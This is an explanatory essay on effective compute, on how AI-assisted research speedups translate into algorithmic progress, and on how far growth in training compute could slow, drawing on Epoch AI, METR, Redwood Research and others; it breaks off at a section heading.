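# How much research speedup would offset slower growth in AI training compute

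## Effective compute and three meanings of research speedup

For years, developers have improved large AI models in two main ways. They have trained them with more computing power, and they have found better methods and data, so that each unit of computing power achieves more. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper, so companies have had to spend more every year. They cannot increase spending forever, and if it levels off, growth in computing power will fall toward the rate at which chips become cheaper.

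Better methods could make up for slower growth in training compute if researchers found them faster. How much faster would they have to find them, and do AI systems, which now do part of the research, speed it up enough? The answers depend on what "speedup" means, because people use "twice as fast" for several different things.

### Training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given performance falls each year.

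Suppose a team trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and it reaches a certain score on a set of tests. A year later, the team uses a new algorithm to reach the same score with half the compute, so algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The team can now use less compute for the same score, or use the full 10²⁴ FLOP again to train a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old algorithm.

That last figure is the model's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic efficiency accumulated since a fixed starting year. If the team also doubles its training compute, effective compute rises fourfold. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, used the same example in a survey of forecasters. It defined growth in effective compute between two dates as how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier date's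 algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency *A* as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires, and capability depends on the product of *A* and training compute *T*.

The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading here because the factor includes gains from better training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, prefers "software progress" for that reason.

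### Why researchers count in logarithms

If training compute grows 4x in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12x. (The 3x is illustrative; published estimates vary widely.) After two years the total is 144x, and after three it is 1,728x. These totals soon become unwieldy, and it is hard to see how much each source contributed.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a growth factor is the number of tenfold steps it contains, or orders of magnitude. A factor of 4 is 0.60 orders of magnitude and a factor of 3 is 0.48, so effective compute grows by 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, which is the same 12x, and by 2.16 over two years. Compute supplies about 56% of this growth and algorithms about 44%. Forecasters often work in these units. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI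 safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates growth of about 15x a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Another reason to prefer logarithms is empirical. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, models gain about the same number of points for every tenfold increase in training compute, roughly 15 based on the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use. A steady rise on the index therefore corresponds to a steady logarithmic rate.

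"Twice as fast" here means that the logarithmic rate of improvement doubles. Algorithms that improve 3x a year gain 0.48 orders of magnitude annually. At twice the speed they gain 0.95, which is 9x rather than 6x, because each year now brings two years of progress at the old rate, or 3 × 3. A yearly gain of 6x would be only 1.63 times as fast as 3x. In general, a speed multiplier *m* turns a yearly factor *a* into *a* to the power *m*.

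Published work mostly follows this convention. For its survey, METR defined a threefold acceleration as two years in which effective compute grows by the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, applies the convention to a doubling time that fell from 7 months to 3.5. That is twice as fast "in log space", although the yearly growth factor rose from a little over 3x to about 10x.

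### Labour uplift, algorithmic multiplier and overall pace

Labour uplift is the factor by which a company's researchers would have to speed up everything they do, including meetings and thinking, to achieve without any AI tools exactly what they achieve now with them. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calls this serial researcher uplift to distinguish it from parallel uplift, where the company gets more researchers instead of faster ones. Increasing the number of researchers by a given factor is worth much less than increasing their speed by the same factor.

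The algorithmic multiplier measures how many times faster algorithmic efficiency grows, in logarithmic terms, than it did without AI help. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development, uses a similar quantity called the "AI R&D progress multiplier", which also excludes growth in compute. Overall pace is the speed of capability progress from all sources, including training compute, relative to its historical speed.

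A large labour uplift produces a smaller increase in the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is a model from the AI company Anthropic) gives a simple version of this calculation, starting from a hypothetical labour uplift of 4. Researchers who work four times as fast still have the same chips for testing their ideas, so they do not get results four times as fast. Redwood guesses that the algorithmic multiplier is the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. The remaining 0.45 is the exponent on experiment compute, which is the compute a developer spends on testing ideas. A labour uplift of 4 therefore gives an algorithmic multiplier of about 2.15.

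Faster research does not directly speed up the growth of a company's stock of chips, so training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to training compute. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast as before (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓).

The result depends a good deal on those shares. With compute growing 4x a year and algorithms 3x, algorithms account for 44% of growth and not two thirds. The same multiplier of 2.15 would raise algorithmic progress from 3x to about 10.6x a year and effective compute growth from 12x to about 42x. In orders of magnitude that is 1.63 a year against 1.08, an overall pace of only 1.5. (For algorithms to supply two thirds of the growth while compute grows 4x, they would have to improve 16x a year.)

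The chain also runs backwards, from a claimed doubling to the labour uplift behind it. With Redwood's constants:

| What doubles | Labour uplift behind it |
|---|---|
| Labour uplift itself | 2 |
| Algorithmic multiplier | about 3.5 |
| Overall pace | about 5.3 |

Specialists can disagree over which row applies. Anthropic has used a doubling of the overall pace of its AI progress as a threshold for concern about automated research. Kwa estimates that the company would cross it at a labour uplift of about 3.5, while Redwood Research estimates about 5.3. Both use an exponent of 0.55, but Kwa's estimate covers only the research step, while Redwood's also includes growth in training compute, which the researchers do not speed up.

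Many published claims start with a count of tasks or lines of code, which must first be converted into a labour uplift. Suppose AI lets researchers write 16 times as much code. If coding used to take half their time and nothing else speeds up, the simplest formula Kwa considers gives a labour uplift of the square root of 16, which is 4. The overall pace would then be 1.75, without accounting for whether the extra code was worth writing.

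People who get a new tool spend more time on the tasks it speeds up. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before AI, the increase in the value of their work, and the speedup on the tasks they do now, and argues that there is reason to expect the first to be the smallest and the last the largest. One of Kwa's examples is a program that draws a map of the dependencies among a project's tasks. AI may produce it many times faster than a person could, but without AI nobody would have made one. An employee may therefore correctly report a large speedup on last week's work even though their labour uplift is much smaller.

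Redwood's chain describes the speed of research at one moment. It leaves out the diminishing returns that set in as researchers use up the easy ideas. It also assumes that training compute keeps growing as before. If that growth slows, the 0.60 in the yearly sum shrinks, and the overall pace drops below 1 unless algorithms make up the loss. The required multiplier is the algorithmic multiplier that brings the sum back to 1.08.

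### What effective compute leaves out

Assigning a new model an effective compute assumes that some amount of training with older methods would have matched its performance, which is not always true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function *f*, such that the new algorithm with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) performs as well as the old one with compute *C*. If the old algorithm's performance levels off below the target, *f* has no value there, because no finite amount of compute would bring the old algorithm to that level. Such gains may be among the most important, and effective compute cannot measure them.

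Even where a match exists, researchers have to decide what counts as equal performance. They have often used a model's accuracy at predicting text, but this misses later training, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. METR resorted to an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

The size of the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared an LSTM, an older neural network design for text, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher level. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the Transformer's line is therefore steeper than the LSTM's, not just shifted sideways. The standard method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*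 (2025) assumes only a sideways shift, so that one number describes the gain at every scale.

Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all share one further improvement, which makes them twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays constant relative to ordinary Transformers. Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year, so the apparent progress comes entirely from the growth in compute.

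The multiplier required to offset a compute slowdown depends on the assumption that a tenfold gain in algorithms can stand in for a tenfold gain in compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how badly this assumption could fail. In their model, capability equals compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the level of algorithms, *A*. With *T* fixed, capability can't exceed *T*², however good the research is. If *T* is 10 and *A* is 100, capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms.

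That model is an extreme case and looks too pessimistic, but algorithmic progress probably depends on scale to some extent. To that extent, a required multiplier calculated from effective compute is too low. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude to reach the scale of leading models. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because growing compute made them worth looking for. If compute were scarce, researchers might look for other algorithms. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

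Effective compute also has some smaller measurement problems. Efficiency gains do not always multiply as the definition suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the improvements between the LSTM and a modern Transformer one at a time, the gains multiplied to 21.7x, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9x. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can look like a huge gain because the usual count omits the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But a developer cannot use distillation to surpass the best existing model, because it requires a better model to learn from. Some advances also save time or energy without changing the number of calculations. And reasoning models get part of their improvement from extra compute each time someone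 uses them, which a measure of training compute does not include.

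## How far growth in training compute could fall

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. The cost of training these models has risen 3.5x a year. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024.

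If developers stopped raising their spending, growth in training compute would eventually fall to about 1.49x. If they could grow only as fast as the chip industry, it would settle near 2.5x.

### Where the older figure of 4x comes from

The estimate of roughly 4x a year comes from longer and broader data. Epoch AI collected data on notable AI models of every kind released between 2010 and May 2024 and found that their training compute grew 4.1x a year (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same figure. Among the ten largest models at each date, growth slowed to 4.2x a year around 2018. Frontier language models alone grew 5.0x a year after mid-2020, but the interval is wide (3.1x to 7.3x).

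The result is sensitive to a few unusual models. Epoch left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3x.

Growth rates of 4x and 5x a year both fit the record fairly well. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If training compute for the largest model had grown 4x a year from there, it would have reached 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023. At 5x a year, it would have reached 8 × 10²⁵. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that month, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵.

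There is less evidence on the last two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, and some of the recent gains in capability seem to have come without much growth in training compute. This makes 4x a year the more cautious baseline. Growth of 4x is 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and 5x is 0.70, so using 5x as the baseline adds 0.10 orders of magnitude a year to the size of any slowdown.

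### Spending, cheaper chips and longer runs

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times how long they run. Epoch AI estimates that for large models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69x a year, chip speed 1.41x and training time 1.53x. These multiply to about 3.6x, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, because some models' records lack some of these details and so each growth rate is based on a different set of models.

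Faster chips cost more, so growth in chip speed partly reflects higher spending. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so Epoch AI calculates that a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Splitting compute growth into spending, performance per dollar and the length of training runs is therefore more useful for seeing what happens when budgets stop rising.

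These parts also overlap. Multiplying 3.5x growth in training cost by 1.49x growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2x, which accounts for the whole trend, even though runs have also lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. This is probably because the cost of a run already reflects its length. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that amortised cost has grown 2.4x a year since 2016. Amortised cost counts only the part of the chips' working life that a run uses, so a run that lasts 1.4 times as long costs 1.4 times as much.

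If the 3.5x follows the same method, spending at a fixed run length has grown 3.5 ÷ 1.4 = 2.5x a year. (The match with the growth in chip sales is a coincidence.) The trend is then 2.5 × 1.49 × 1.4, or about 5.2x a year. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for a little over half of this growth, cheaper computing for about a quarter and longer runs for a fifth. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reaches a similar result from older figures, with spending growth of 2.6x and price-performance growth of 1.35x giving 3.5x a year without longer runs.

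Longer training runs will probably soon stop adding to compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts early commits to older methods and chips. In the simplest version of this argument, a model must be ready on a fixed date, and a run of *T* years uses the methods and chips available when it starts. The number of calculations grows in proportion to *T*, but if methods and chips together improve by a factor of *g* each year, starting *T* years early makes each year of training less effective by a factor of *g* to the power *T*. The best run length is then 1/ln *g* years. With algorithms improving 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x, *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

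That matches Epoch's median (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, frontier runs reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Growth in training compute would then drop from 5x to about 3.6x, even if spending kept rising as before. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, estimated 3.2x for runs of fixed length. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several data centres.

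The same formula implies that faster research would also reduce training compute, because shorter training runs would become optimal. If algorithms improved twice as fast, at 9x a year instead of 3x, the best run length would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8. Developers using the same chips would then take a one-time loss of up to 44% of their training compute. Redwood Research expects runs to shorten somewhat for this reason.

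### What remains when spending stops rising

With the budget and run length fixed, a developer can increase training compute only by getting more computing power for each dollar. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the systems used to train frontier models grow 3.55x in computing power and 2.35x in cost each year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the essay considers out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending levels off, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance, which the essay puts at 1.4x a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years, or about 19 years at 1.49x a year.

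The 1.49x estimate comes from only 12 quarters of sales, and its 90% interval is 1.36x to 1.66x. It uses the chips' advertised peak speeds and leaves out the cost of servers, networking and buildings. Epoch's earlier estimate, from a different dataset, was 1.35x. Price-performance rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Rental prices can also rise for a while, as they did in early 2026, when tight supply raised the price of an hour on an AI chip by about 30%.

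Chip prices could also fall faster if demand weakened. Nvidia earns large profit margins, and a reply to *Slowdown After 2028* argues that these would shrink once investment stopped growing. The essay answers that eliminating margins could cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%, a one-time gain equivalent to 2.8 years of growth at 1.4x a year. Another estimate in the discussion, based on supply, multiplies improvement in chip designs (1.2x a year) by growth in the area of silicon that factories produce for AI (1.3x a year), which gives 1.56x a year after the slowdown.

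### Outgrowing the chip supply

The leading developers have been growing faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power, and the five developers with the most computing power used less than half.

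If a developer's compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, the developer's share of the total rises by a third each year. A share that starts at 20% doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, the developer's compute can grow only about as fast as the total supply. A developer can also move chips from other work into training, but the share of its chips used for training has a limit too.

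If the largest developers did reach that point, the industry as a whole would have to buy 4x as much computing power each year to keep up 4x growth. With price-performance improving 1.49x a year, spending would have to rise 2.7x a year. Starting from the roughly $1 trillion of AI capital spending that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, three years of 2.7x growth would bring spending to roughly $19 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of today's world output. Even 2.5x growth in compute would require spending to rise about 1.7x a year, to $4.7 trillion in 2030. The 2.5x rate is therefore hard to sustain for long without very large economic returns from AI.

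### The lag between purchases and installed chips

Developers train on all the chips they have access to, not just the ones bought this year, so a slowdown in purchases takes several years to show up in the installed stock.

Suppose purchases, measured in computing power, have grown 2.5x a year for a long time, and nobody retires any chips. If this year's purchases are 1 unit, last year's were 0.4 and the previous year's 0.16. Adding up all past years gives a stock of 1.67 units. Spending then levels off, and purchases grow only 1.49x a year:

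| Years after the slowdown | Purchases | Stock at year's end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.5x |
| 1 | 1.49 | 3.16 | 1.9x |
| 2 | 2.22 | 5.38 | 1.7x |
| 3 | 3.31 | 8.68 | 1.6x |

Over the three years, the stock grows 5.2x. If its growth had dropped immediately to 1.49x a year, it would have grown 3.3x. Even if purchases stopped growing, the stock would still grow 1.6x in the first year and about 1.4x in the second.

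Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also ignores retirements, on the grounds that recent shipments make up most of the stock. In the example, 84% of the stock at the start is less than two years old. The assumption weakens after a long slowdown. With purchases growing 2.5x a year, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of the stock, but at a steady 1.49x they make up 20%, so retiring them would noticeably reduce the stock. Installation adds a further delay of perhaps one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use.

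### When growth might slow

Larger computing projects take longer to build, and investors want to see returns on one before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to this cycle. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and investment on the scale of $300 billion may require new chip factories, which take four or five years. Simple extrapolation suggests a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but these delays push it back to about 2035.

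The delays may be shorter. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch concedes that the extra delay might be only half as long. Investors may also commit money before they see returns, as they have so far. Epoch's extrapolation started from growth of 2.2x a year in OpenAI's compute spending, but OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total.

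Money could still run short. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital expenditures that year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. The Information already describes capital as the main bottleneck.

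Chip factories are another constraint. Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that AI chips took up perhaps 15% of factory capacity, so AI chip production could double fewer than three times before the industry needs new factories. It expected compute growth to slow around 2029, and progress in AI to slow perhaps two or three years later. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, has not expanded fast enough to meet AI demand.

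OpenAI's own spending projections suggest a slowdown at a similar date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts them into computing power, assuming that price-performance keeps improving at its past rate. In the resulting projection, compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

A slowdown before then looks less likely, judging by what companies bought and borrowed in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The total computing power of Google's AI chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August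 2024, or about 3.3x a year.

Lenders have also funded projects well beyond a developer's current income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Google or the chip company Broadcom backed most of the loans, promising to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Investors lent $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Broadcom and its partners intend the arrangement to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, over ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Demand isn't holding growth back either. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that use of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

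Growth already shows some signs of slowing. Quarterly chip sales grew about 6x in 2023, compared with 2.5x now, although Epoch AI found no statistically significant slowdown since 2024. OpenAI expected its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, down from about 3x before, though its computing power would grow faster than that as chips become more efficient.

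Training compute can also grow faster or slower than total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training in 2025 and a larger share in 2024. If serving customers keeps taking a larger share, training compute will grow more slowly than the company's total. But developers could keep training compute growing at 5x for another year or two by moving chips out of other work.

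Most of the financial commitments run to 2027 or 2028, so they are good evidence against an early collapse in growth but weak evidence about 2029 and later. The limit on run length could take effect sooner because it does not depend on investors.

### Three scenarios

The required multiplier depends on how far compute growth falls below its old rate of 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. Three lower rates span the plausible range, all with run length fixed:

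| Scenario | Yearly growth in training compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 4x | 0.60 | 1,024x |
| Growth limited by chip supply | 2.5x | 0.40 | 98x |
| Flat spending | 1.49x | 0.17 | 7.3x |
| No growth | 1x | 0 | 1x |

Training compute would grow 2.5x a year if the leading developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips but chip sales kept growing at their present rate. This is the most likely next stage, and it could begin before 2030. Growth in experiment compute would probably slow too, because developers run their experiments on the same stock of chips.

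Growth in training compute would fall to 1.49x a year only if investors stopped increasing their spending altogether, and because of the lag, it would take several more years to fall that far. If price-performance also returned to its older trend of 1.35x a year, compute would grow by 0.13 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.17.

Zero growth is an extreme case. Spending on chips would have to fall by about a third every year to keep the computing power of new purchases constant, and the installed stock would still grow until retirements caught up with purchases. Training compute could stop growing sooner if a law capped it or if developers used all their new chips to serve customers.

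## How fast algorithms improve without AI help

Algorithmic progress is the other source of growth in effective compute, and it is much harder to measure than training compute. Published estimates range from under 2x to about 60x a year. At 2x a year, algorithms add 0.30 orders of magnitude to effective compute each year, half of what training compute adds when it grows 4x a year. At 10x they add 1.00, so a slowdown in training compute would matter much less.

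To measure the rate of algorithmic progress directly, someone would have to train a huge model with methods from several years ago. Nobody has much reason to pay for that, so researchers infer the rate from existing models or from experiments on small ones.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Estimates disagree partly because some measure catch-up progress and others measure frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better algorithms improve the best models for a given growth in compute.

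The highest estimates measure catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed to match an earlier level of capability falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked at twelve levels of a benchmark index and found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted through those models gives a rate for each level. The median rate was 16x a year and a weighted average was 57x. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x, and some of the lines were fitted to only two or three models. Scher forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

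Catching up to a capability level is easier than reaching it first, partly because developers can use distillation and partly because they already know the level is attainable. Critics of Scher's estimate added that newer models are more closely tuned to popular benchmarks.

Even catch-up can look slow over longer periods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 online essay that disputes the high estimates, compares OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 with nanochat, a small open-source model that matches it. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat seven years later costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay's rough breakdown of this drop is 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from running the chips more efficiently, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of calculations needed for training, by a combined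 40x, or about 1.7x a year.

To keep improving the best models as compute growth slows, a developer needs algorithmic progress at the frontier. Scher's figures are probably too high as estimates of that progress.

### Fitting one formula to many past models

The first well-known estimate came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. But Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends heavily on the chosen level of performance. Old models can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little, but they might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, which makes almost all the progress look algorithmic.

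Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided a single target by fitting one formula to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the amount of text it learned from. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms shrink and the error falls toward *E*.

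To include algorithmic progress, they replaced *N* and *D* with an effective model size and an effective amount of data, each of which grows exponentially with the calendar year. A later model can then have a lower error than an earlier one with the same *N* and *D*. The growth rates that best fit the historical record show how quickly better methods substitute for larger models and more text. They found that the compute needed for a given error halves about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. Most people round this to 3x. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data.

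The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any date. If the companies that train the largest models also have the best methods, the formula may not correctly separate the effect of model size from the effect of better methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate substantially in either direction, and that the true rate could be as little as one-ninth of the estimate.

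The estimate also covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers later teach the model to follow instructions or to reason. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models' gains on some science and mathematics tests were equivalent to using about 10x more training compute.

### Comparing models across benchmarks

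Scores on practical tests capture some of the gains from post-training, but most tests become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It then assumes that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

The number *k* measures the benefit of extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data. Estimating *k* requires models that differ in size but not in method, so the paper uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and gets an average of 0.168. With that value of *k*, *b* rises by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. Since *e* to the power 0.297/0.168 is about 6, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth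 of the compute.

Because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimated rate of progress. Llama 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and progress of 4x a year. Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x, and the researchers could not explain the large difference. The full range across the three families is 1x to 50x. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms for their date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

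A simpler comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a rate of 2x to 5x a year from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's models. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch's survey and led both studies above, still guesses that the rate is about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

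### Removing innovations one at a time

The methods so far estimate total algorithmic progress, but not how much each innovation contributed. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with individual innovations removed and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute.

To compare this with the historical record, they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer improves compute efficiency by 352x. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, improves it by another 3.7x, and the remaining innovations by 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year.

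For the same period, they put the total from Ho and colleagues at 22,000x. That averages about 2.5x a year over eleven years, so the two results are closer than they first appear. At 2.8x a year, efficiency would reach 22,000x in under ten years. The extrapolation is also uncertain. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% moves the total to anywhere from 485x to about 36,000x, or from 1.8x to 2.6x a year.

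Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better data, but Patel and Han did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by 12x and better recipes by 3.7x.

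The two gains would multiply to 44x, but switching from the oldest recipe and data to the newest gave only about 15x in total, or 1.57x a year (interval 1.49x to 1.65x). This rate is probably too low for leading developers, because the experiment used small models and public data and left out post-training and text written by AI models. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too.

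### Algorithms whose benefit grows with compute

Researchers call an algorithm scale-dependent if, like the Transformer, it saves a larger factor of compute in larger training runs. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the avoidable part of the error is proportional to compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in training compute more than doubles the factor of compute that the Transformer saves. Switching to the Transformer and to Chinchilla scaling, which is also scale-dependent, accounts for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale.

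Gains of this kind arrive more slowly if compute grows more slowly. The advantage of the increasingly large Transformers described earlier over the LSTM grew 63% a year because compute grew about 4.1x a year. On the same curve, if compute grew 1.49x a year, the advantage would grow only about 15% a year.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that most past progress in pretraining depended on growing compute in this way. Its calculation uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 7 months (3.3x a year) when compute grows at its historical rate, but every 13 months (1.9x a year) when compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the improvement at fixed compute comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

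The true effect may be larger. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant 2x improvement. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with scale. One estimates a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20x gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain from post-training may also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before reinforcement learning can reward its successes, but nobody has measured this well.

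Slower compute growth could also make new algorithms harder to find. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so it seemed to offer little. It became important only when models grew. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even as fewer companies could afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects of scale.

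Some newer methods help less at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helps small models but stops helping once there is enough compute. If each increase in scale makes new algorithms possible, past discoveries are a poor guide to how many remain to be found at today's scale, and progress with fixed compute could be faster than the historical calculation suggests.

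### Davidson's example

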